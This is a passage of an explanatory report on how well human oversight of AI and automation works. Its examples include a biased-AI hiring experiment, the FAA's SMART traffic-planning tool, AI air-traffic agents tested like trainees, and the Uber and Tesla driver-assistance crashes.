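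A much larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had different results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if they picked good workers or reliable borrowers.

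The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. In the instructions, the researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, as the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and they followed neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, though that gain may be partly artificial because the AI was trained on the same applicants it graded.

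Yet the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing bias over nationality. Small effects on individual choices were enough to change the overall pattern, even among people who rejected much of the advice. So an agency can't infer that its staff are filtering out the machine's bias just because they often reject its advice.

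Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their measurements only partly support this. People who preferred a type of applicant did choose that type more often, but the effect was the same size whether they had advice from either AI or no advice at all. This is evidence against the idea that advice gives people's prejudices more influence, at least in this setting. Together with the two earlier experiments, it suggests that selective adherence is a real risk but doesn't occur in every setting.

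The Joint Research Centre's team also interviewed 13 of the participants, who wanted to know whether past decisions had turned out well and when they should override the AI. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If officials feel the same way, a reviewer is a poor safeguard against a bias that the agency has built into its policy.

### The order of judgment

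A person can answer before seeing the machine's recommendation, or see the recommendation along with the case. Berger and colleagues counted 236 results in which people saw the machine's output while deciding and 114 in which they first decided alone. The remaining 20 used other arrangements, such as advice on request or after a delay.

Seeing the machine's recommendation first can direct a person's attention, so that a radiologist searches less carefully outside a marked spot, or stops early if nothing is marked. Answering before seeing the recommendation protects against this, because the person has to examine the case without help. It also produces the record an agency needs to check whether people correct the machine's errors. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which they reduced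 overreliance.

But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, as clinicians seem to have done in the four studies without synergy. Answering first can therefore lead them to trust the machine too little instead of too much. It also takes longer, so a service may have time for it in only some cases.

### Time and complexity

According to earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may both increase overreliance. An official who has to review 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day, for example, has 48 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice a missing document, but not to read a file and form an independent view, and accepting the recommendation is the quickest way to keep up.

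An agency makes this worse if rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, for instance because staff must justify each rejection in writing. Officials also have good reason to accept a recommendation if they are blamed for overrides that go wrong but not for accepting bad recommendations. The same paper cites evidence that accountability to other people reduces automation bias, but that benefit probably depends on holding staff responsible for both kinds of mistake.

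### When the machine is rarely wrong

The selectivity that a reviewer needs rises steeply once the machine is rarely wrong. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The reviewer makes decisions more accurate than the machine's own only if

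c × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose the reviewer corrects 80% of the machine's errors, which would be impressive. The table shows the largest share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer could change to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy.

| Machine's error rate | Expected errors in 30 cases | Largest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 8 | 30% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.08% |

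The first row is for the AI that scored 73% on birds and hotel reviews. Even a careless reviewer could improve on that machine. But if a machine gets one answer in a thousand wrong, a reviewer who wrongly changes one right answer in every thousand does more harm than good, unless the errors they catch are more serious than the ones they introduce.

Rare errors also affect attention. Participants in the meta-analysis's experiments typically decided 30 cases. With a machine that errs 1% of the time, about three-quarters of them would see no error. Real staff may work for days without seeing one, and they probably look less carefully as time goes on. Experiments with frequent errors can't measure this decline, so they may make human review look more effective than it would be with software that rarely errs.

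One remedy is to insert test cases with known answers, so that reviewers meet errors more often and managers can see how many they catch. This has to be done safely, for example by stopping a false recommendation before it affects a patient or a flight. Reviewers who expect planted errors might reject more good advice, so an agency should measure how often they do this (f) as well as how often they catch errors (c).

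### What short laboratory tasks cannot show

All 370 results came from laboratory or online studies in which participants had only one task to do. For 332 of the results, participants attended a single session. Official work differs from these studies in ways that could make human review better or worse than the results suggest.

Training and experience could help. Staff who use a tool for years can learn where it fails, especially if they receive feedback, though a software update might make that knowledge out of date. Expertise alone is unlikely to be enough, because average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Long use may also weaken the skills staff need to judge a case without the tool, a decline that nobody could detect in an hour.

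Laboratory tasks can also leave out the "broken leg" facts that give staff good reason to overrule a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. This made the comparison fair, but such tests will understate how well reviewers perform when they know something the software doesn't.

Other pressures have the opposite effect. Participants in an experiment don't usually have a telephone ringing, a queue of people waiting or a supervisor who wants cases closed. They may have volunteered, and they know someone is studying their decisions. Screening trials and simulator trials with air traffic controllers use trained staff on realistic work, so they deserve more weight than online tasks when an agency in those fields chooses its oversight arrangement.

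Agencies could also run their own comparisons. Vaccaro warns in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and the article recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination. Where the law forbids the machine to decide alone, an agency can still record what the machine would have decided and compare that with the official's decision once the outcome is known. The record will be incomplete because the official's decision often determines which outcomes anyone observes. For example, if a screening programme does not recall a patient whom the software flagged and the radiologist cleared, it may take years to learn whether the software or the radiologist was right.

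## Advice and shared control in air traffic control

The time a person has to check what software proposes differs between the layers of air traffic control. Traffic managers plan the flow of flights hours or days ahead. Controllers at regional centers work minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart. Tower controllers decide who may use a runway, often within seconds. The FAA's SMART tool advises the traffic managers. Software that would separate aircraft by itself still runs only in simulators, and in a British test such software did not meet the safety standard for trainee controllers.

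### How much time each layer leaves

| Layer | How far ahead | A typical decision | Time to review advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | Hours to weeks | Delay or reroute a flight before it departs | Minutes to hours |
| Separation en route | Minutes, up to about an hour | Climb, descend or turn an aircraft | Seconds to several minutes |
| Tower | Seconds to a few minutes | Let an aircraft land or a vehicle cross | Seconds |

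Each en route controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an experimental program designed around the usual look-ahead times. It covers every aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes, and simulates their paths up to an hour ahead.

The time a controller has to think about a piece of advice can be much shorter than that. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are d nautical miles apart and closing at v miles a minute. They must stay at least five miles apart, and it takes m minutes to give an instruction and for the aircraft to move clear. The time left for review is

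(d − 5)/v − m.

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 miles a minute. If m is two minutes, an invented figure, and the software flags the conflict when the jets are 75 miles apart, the controller has about two minutes and 40 seconds to consider its solution. At 50 miles, the controller has one minute. But if one jet is 20 miles behind another and flying 60 knots faster, the controller has 13 minutes. A rule that a person must approve every instruction would therefore be easy to follow in some conflicts and unworkable in others.

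An airliner landing at 140 knots covers a kilometre in about 14 seconds, so a tower controller who stops to assess a warning about a vehicle on the runway might lose the chance to act on it.

The layers also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a traffic manager approves a bad route, the likely result is congestion, and controllers can still keep the aircraft apart. If an en route controller misses a conflict, onboard collision avoidance equipment may still prevent a crash. After a mistake on the runway, little can prevent an accident except the alertness of pilots and drivers. Planning is therefore a sensible place to start with software advice, because people have the most time to check the advice there and others can catch what they miss.

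### How SMART works

SMART is a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside the FAA's existing systems, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet on the tool. A recommendation passes through five steps:

1. The software gathers data on weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing.
2. It predicts where too many flights will compete for the same airspace or runway, and recommends different routes or departure times. It updates these recommendations as conditions change during the day.
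3. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
4. The Command Center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.
5. Controllers handle the traffic that results, and they alone remain responsible for keeping it separated.

Ryan (2026) describes the human steps in this chain in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, the company that built the software, compared the tool to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. "The machine never makes a decision," he told NPR in an interview that KUNR published as *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*.

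FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that the agency would also use SMART to give airlines recommendations on their schedules, and denied that it meant to "nationalise" the schedules (CAPA, *FAA Administrator*, 2026). At a House hearing on December 1, he said the FAA was validating the tool with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit (MeriTalk, *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). An airline planner reviewing a suggestion knows the airline's aircraft and passengers well, but has less reason to care whether the new route adds to the work in a busy sector.

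The local manager is better placed to judge that. The software has data on how many controllers are on duty, but the manager may know that two of them are new or that everyone is at the end of a long shift. Such a fact can justify an override, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The specialists in Washington and Warrenton are less likely to know this, so the three stages of review are not three independent checks.

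Usually one person accepts a recommendation and another has to cope with the result. If a manager approves a schedule that sends more aircraft through a sector at once, the controller there must separate them. On October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA whether controllers could override a recommendation that local managers had accepted, and whether the agency recorded overrides. Without such a record, the FAA couldn't tell whether its reviewers improve on the software.

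The $875 million that press reports often give as SMART's price is the value of a 12-year contract covering two products, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The other product, Flow Management Data and Services, will become the technical backbone of the Command Center. Bedford told the House that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centers. This limits the damage SMART could do today, because controllers would keep their radar and radios if it failed. But SMART is an enhancement within Flow Management Data and Services, and traffic managers may find it harder to plan without SMART once the older system is gone.

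### What the pilot has measured

The FAA planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, but extended it nationwide on day 50, November 10. Bedford explained that aviation companies and other users had asked to test it on routes outside the capital region. Ryan reports that by then the FAA was crediting SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each.

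Those savings come to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel, from three or four reroutes a day. That is a plausible start for a limited trial, but weak evidence for the arrangement as a whole. In its announcement, the FAA did not say how many recommendations traffic managers rejected, how the flights affected by those rejections fared, or what managers would have done without the software. Managers were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART existed. A shorter route for one flight can also delay others, so the total delay across the airspace matters more than the savings for the rerouted flights.

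Other results are single examples. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* repeats the agency's claim that the tool saved 42 minutes on a flight from Tampa to Dallas. Bedford told the House about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecast could have helped planners find routes around it. His claim is hypothetical, but the FAA could test it by running data from past storms through the software.

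When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. He said that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. These are reasons to expect little harm, but they don't show any benefit.

A comparison of delays before and after November 10 would not settle the matter either, because the FAA halted flights nationwide for about five hours on November 13. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that an update to the network connecting the air traffic system had caused a system crash. By that evening more than 10,000 flights were late and 4,000 cancelled, according to *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026). Air Space Intelligence denied that SMART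 was involved. Whatever the cause, the disruption would hide savings of a few minutes on a few flights a day.

In a better test, the FAA would have the software record its recommendations without showing them to anyone on randomly chosen days, then compare those days with the rest. This would measure augmentation. Measuring synergy would also require a simulation to estimate how the software's plans would have worked if everyone had followed them.

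### The objections

On launch day, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend SMART. He objected to using his constituents as "guinea pigs" and said he had learned that controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained on the system (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. A week later, Beyer still helped lead the lawmakers' letter asking the FAA to pause. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes his condition that the agency show the tool is safe and reliable through controller feedback and independently verified testing.

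The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". The FAA answers that the tool has no part in separating aircraft. That addresses the fear that SMART will steer two aircraft into each other, but a false forecast could still send too many aircraft to a sector with too few controllers. The controllers would probably keep those aircraft apart, but with more work and a smaller margin for error.

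Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no involvement in SMART's design, testing or implementation. Major airlines, however, took an active part. According to Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, the union added that it therefore couldn't assess the tool's effect on the workforce, and that new technology should support controllers' experience, training and judgment. This complaint is about process and doesn't show that the tool is unsafe. Controllers' involvement still matters for safety, because they see the effects of a bad plan first and could tell the developers which recommendations go wrong.

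Representative Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the unions would agree if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, but that they were saying the opposite. However, the union may not speak for every controller. Giaritelli (2026), in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, heard from more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers and said the system was at a breaking point. They chose to come forward, so we can't infer from their number how common that view is.

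Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, objected mainly to the publicity. He told NPR that SMART was a step in the right direction but would not cure the staffing shortage, which forces many controllers to work mandatory overtime. Software can fit traffic to the number of controllers on duty, but it cannot increase that number. The FAA also promises both more airspace capacity and a lighter workload for controllers, but if airlines fill the new capacity with extra flights, controllers will be as busy as before. To lighten their workload, the FAA would have to leave some of that capacity unused.

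### Machines that would separate aircraft

Air traffic controllers have tools that predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but no system in operation automates the decision of how to keep aircraft apart, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They attribute half a century of slow progress partly to researchers testing their programs on simplified versions of the job, so they gave software the same practical exams as human trainees.

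NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, puts new trainees through a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. The UK regulator sets requirements for what the course must cover. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the exercises in a simulator and tested two software agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its constraints.

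Each agent sat three 30-minute exams in a fictional sector. An instructor watched and graded each one and wrote a report, and a separate assessor then gave an overall verdict on each skill. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
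| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In the exams described in the assessors' published safety comments, both agents kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. They failed on safety because instructors want a controller to ensure separation as well as maintain it. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height at which another is crossing its path. A controller could let it climb all the way, expecting it to be clear in time. A safer controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed, so that they would still be safe if the radio failed or the pilot responded slowly. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

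This standard matters even more when a person has to supervise the agent. A controller who takes over has time to work out what is happening if the agent has left the aircraft safe without further instructions. If the agent instead relies on giving each instruction at the right moment, the controller must notice a failure and act before the next instruction is due. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a count of collisions or near misses, which would not have shown this difference.

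Some of Hawk's improvement may not carry over to new traffic, because its developers revised it after reading the assessor's comments and appear to have tested it again on the same three exams. The exams also left out radio communication. The agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, while real controllers have to catch misheard altitudes and notice when a pilot doesn't reply.

To check the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64, well above chance. Instructors were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. But they did not fully agree, which is a reason not to rely on one observer's verdict.

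The exams tested each agent without a controller working alongside it. Carvell and colleagues used the trainees' runs to check the grading and do not report how trainees scored on the same exams. The results therefore can't show augmentation or synergy, and an agent that fails alone might still be a useful adviser. The simulator could be used to test agents in that role, since *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that qualified controllers can question an agent, intervene in its run and replay it.

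### Advice that a controller can check

An advisory system is of little use if controllers cannot follow its reasoning in the time they have. Kent and colleagues note that optimising software often produces paths that satisfy every mathematical constraint but look erratic to controllers, who then trust the software less. Such paths are also hard to describe to a pilot in standard radio phrases. Similarly, in the first round of the UK exams, instructors graded Hawk higher than Falcon for controlling, because Hawk's techniques were recognisable, while Falcon selected the most efficient path over an orderly, repeatable one.

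Mallard's designers tried to make its advice checkable by limiting its options. A controller who can turn an aircraft to any multiple of five degrees and send it to any of 20 heights has 1,440 options, and more than two million for a pair. Mallard instead assigns aircraft to fixed lanes seven nautical miles apart, and resolves conflicts with moves that controllers already use, such as shifting both aircraft to parallel lanes. It tests each plan in simulation against wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact, and rejects plans that fail. A person can see which conflict prompted an instruction and which standard move it uses.

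The design may help, but the evidence for it is preliminary. Kent and colleagues report walkthroughs with UK controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, but no measurements of how often controllers accepted Mallard's advice or whether they rejected it at the right times. Because Mallard repeats its whole cycle every few seconds, no one could approve every revised plan. A controller would instead have to review individual instructions shortly before Mallard issued them.

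A designer could go further and match the advice to each controller's own style. This would probably raise acceptance, but acceptance alone is the wrong goal. Software that imitates a controller's habits may also repeat the controller's errors and so correct fewer of them, as with the photographs Steyvers and colleagues used. A better design would recommend familiar moves but let the software search for conflicts by its own method. Planting errors in the advice would show whether a high acceptance rate was due to good advice or careless review.

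### Human error and two collisions

In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a chain of human errors had caused the collision, according to Common Dreams. In March 2026, an Air Canada plane and a fire truck collided on a runway at LaGuardia Airport, killing two people and injuring dozens. Both accidents happened in a system where people make nearly all the decisions. The lawmakers who wanted SMART paused cited both as evidence that the country needed safer air travel.

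Neither accident is a good argument for SMART. The tool plans traffic before departure and gives no instructions for separating aircraft, so it would not have warned a controller that a helicopter was in a jet's path or that a truck was on a runway. At most it might have reduced the number of aircraft a controller had to handle, and the FAA has published no measurement of that effect. Warnings about aircraft or vehicles on a collision course belong to the layers where a person has seconds or minutes to respond and the least time to check whether a warning is false.

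"Human error" is also a poor guide to what a machine should take over. The phrase can cover mistakes by the people who design routes and decide how many controllers to put on a shift, as well as by pilots and controllers. Replacing a pilot or controller with software would leave the mistakes in route design and staffing in place. To know whether software would have prevented a collision, investigators would have to identify which error it would have caught and whether it would have done so in time.

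Accident reports also cover only the errors that nobody corrected. During the nationwide ground stop in November 2026, pilots and controllers got every aircraft down safely while communications were failing. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), Nick Daniels, the union's president and a controller for 27 years, said that when a radio frequency cuts out, a controller finds a nearby colleague whose frequency still reaches the aircraft and gets the pilot to switch to it. Daniels has an interest in stressing his members' skill, but someone still had to guide the planes down, even if everyone was safe because they had all landed, as his interviewer suggested. A fair comparison between controllers and software would have to count such rescues along with the collisions. The UK exams involved no radio, so they did not test for these rescues.

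## The machine acts and a person watches

The controllers who got aircraft down safely during the November ground stop were already directing the traffic when their radios began to fail. Someone supervising a machine that drives a car or runs a metro line starts from a worse position, because they may have watched for days without having to do anything. If the machine fails, they have to notice the failure, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out, all before the harm occurs.

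### Four steps in a few seconds

A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Suppose that a driver-assistance system is controlling the steering and speed, and doesn't recognise a lorry standing in the lane five seconds ahead. The driver can stop in time only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ T − v/2a,

where T is the time to impact at the current speed, v is the speed, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. Hard braking on a dry road takes off about 7 metres per second every second, which makes v/2a about 2.2 seconds. That leaves 2.8 seconds for all four steps. A driver who takes one second longer hits the lorry at nearly 75 km/h.

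Any of the steps can also fail. A driver may see the lorry but assume the car has detected it too. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure), the driver would complete all four about 81% of the time.

### Why people watch badly

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers often create this problem while trying to remove human error. They consider operators unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for faults, and they lose the skills needed to take over through lack of practice.

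Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, which test how long people can keep watching for rare events. According to her summary, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then someone must notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months is unlikely to check. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

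A road gives a person more to look at than a dial does, so the half-hour figure may not apply exactly to drivers. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation, and that studies disagree on whether automation changes the driver's mental workload. Still, even on a busy road, a driver watching for the automation to fail is watching for a rare event.

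Attention alone is also not enough. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over has no such preparation. Automation can also hide a fault. If a control system keeps adding coolant to make up for a leak, the temperature will look normal until the coolant runs out.

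This matters less when the system can simply stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A metro can often stop a train and give staff time to investigate, but an aircraft has to keep flying while someone works out what is wrong.

### More automation, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people recover less well from failures when the machine normally does more of the work. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later functions, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information, or if it gave people less control within the same function.

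For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. A tau of 1 means the results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
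| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance after a breakdown. The findings on workload and awareness were less consistent. Tau measures only how regular a pattern is, so an agency can't use these figures to estimate how many more failures its staff would mishandle.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of software.

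Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection criteria were reasonable but doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the whole system's behaviour is hard to foresee. Their objection is a good reason to test a particular control room before relying on these averages, but it is not evidence that operators there would recover well.

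### Constant attention or a warning first

The driver's job differs between Level 2 and Level 3 on the automation scale of the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system, known as driver assistance, controls the steering and speed but may fail without warning, so the driver must watch the road constantly and perform all four steps. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself within its operational design domain and warns the driver before handing back control. The driver may look away until then but must respond to the warning.

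A Level 3 car therefore detects the problem, but the driver still has to understand the situation. Drivers who take up other tasks become less aware of the traffic than people driving manually. Being able to watch a film is much of the appeal of such a car, but watching one makes it harder to take over.

The length of the warning before a car hands over control should depend on the slowest drivers as well as the average one. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of drivers can take over safely within four seconds and 97% within ten. A ten-second warning would be more than twice as long as the typical driver needs, but the driver would still not be ready in 300 of every 10,000 handovers. The measured takeover time should also run until the driver has safe control of the car, because someone can grab the wheel in a second without knowing what is in the next lane.

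Even a system designed to give people ample warning can do so only if it detects the problem. A car that misclassifies an obstacle as harmless will not warn its driver about it.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

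| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle, and later for an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determines that it can't avoid a collision and relies on the operator to act |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

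The operator had been streaming a television show. She started steering about one second after she looked up, which was quick but far too late. The car alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact, according to *Blind Spot*, a shorter account of the crash.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The stopping calculation above supports this. The car was travelling at 45 mph when it detected Herzberg, so an operator who saw her at that moment would have had nearly four seconds to start braking. The road had street lighting, but it was night, so a person might have seen her later than the sensors did.

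The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to become less watchful when a machine usually works. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had footage that would have shown whether operators were paying attention, but rarely checked it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

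This operator had enough time to act, unlike many people who take the blame for an automated system. But Uber had given her a task that people predictably fail at, and had removed most of the protection against that failure.

### Autopilot and its drivers

Uber could have checked on its employees each day, but a carmaker leaves the same supervisory task to customers whom nobody trains or manages. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steers the car and controls its speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating it in 2021 after reports that Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles.

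In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators describe their review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant, or the evidence was unclear. Three types accounted for 467 of the rest:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
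- In 145, the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, while the cruise control stayed on.

Fortune (2024) gives the toll of these 467 crashes as 14 deaths and 54 injuries.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for under two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined drivers' reactions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

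The third type of crash shows how the second step, understanding, can fail. Of the 55 that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering. Control had passed to the driver, who may have been watching the road and still believed that the car was steering.

Many drivers using Autopilot crashed into hazards they had plenty of time to see, but this does not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than an unaided driver. A review of crashes leaves out every driver who took over in time, so the 82% does not describe Autopilot drivers in general. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags.

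NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and found Tesla an outlier because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which may lead drivers to think the car needs less supervision than it does.

### Recalls and newer evidence

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve these checks. The remedy, mostly a software update, included larger warnings, closer monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now watch the road.

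The early signs were poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, covering all three types. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. Tesla had also added an option that makes it more obvious when a driver has overridden the steering, but left it off by default in cars already on the road. Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, since it might have prevented others. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update so that it could compare crash rates.

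Attention has since shifted to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also needs constant supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a September 2026 letter in which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Videos that people choose to post cannot show how common this is, but if they are genuine, the checks sometimes miss even a sleeping driver.

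A second NHTSA investigation is examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust has reduced its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver. In March 2026, the agency expanded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that the system was on.

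Such confirmation is important because first reports can be wrong. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) as engaged in three other fatal crashes, but that the records are redacted, which leaves the public with little information.

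### How well the remedies work

Monitoring the supervisor's attention is the most common remedy, but each type of sensor can miss some kinds of inattention. Before the recall, drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A sensor that checks for hands on the wheel cannot detect whether the driver is looking ahead. A camera can track the driver's eyes if nothing blocks its view, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune that he doubted much analysis had shown that Tesla's remedy would improve safety.

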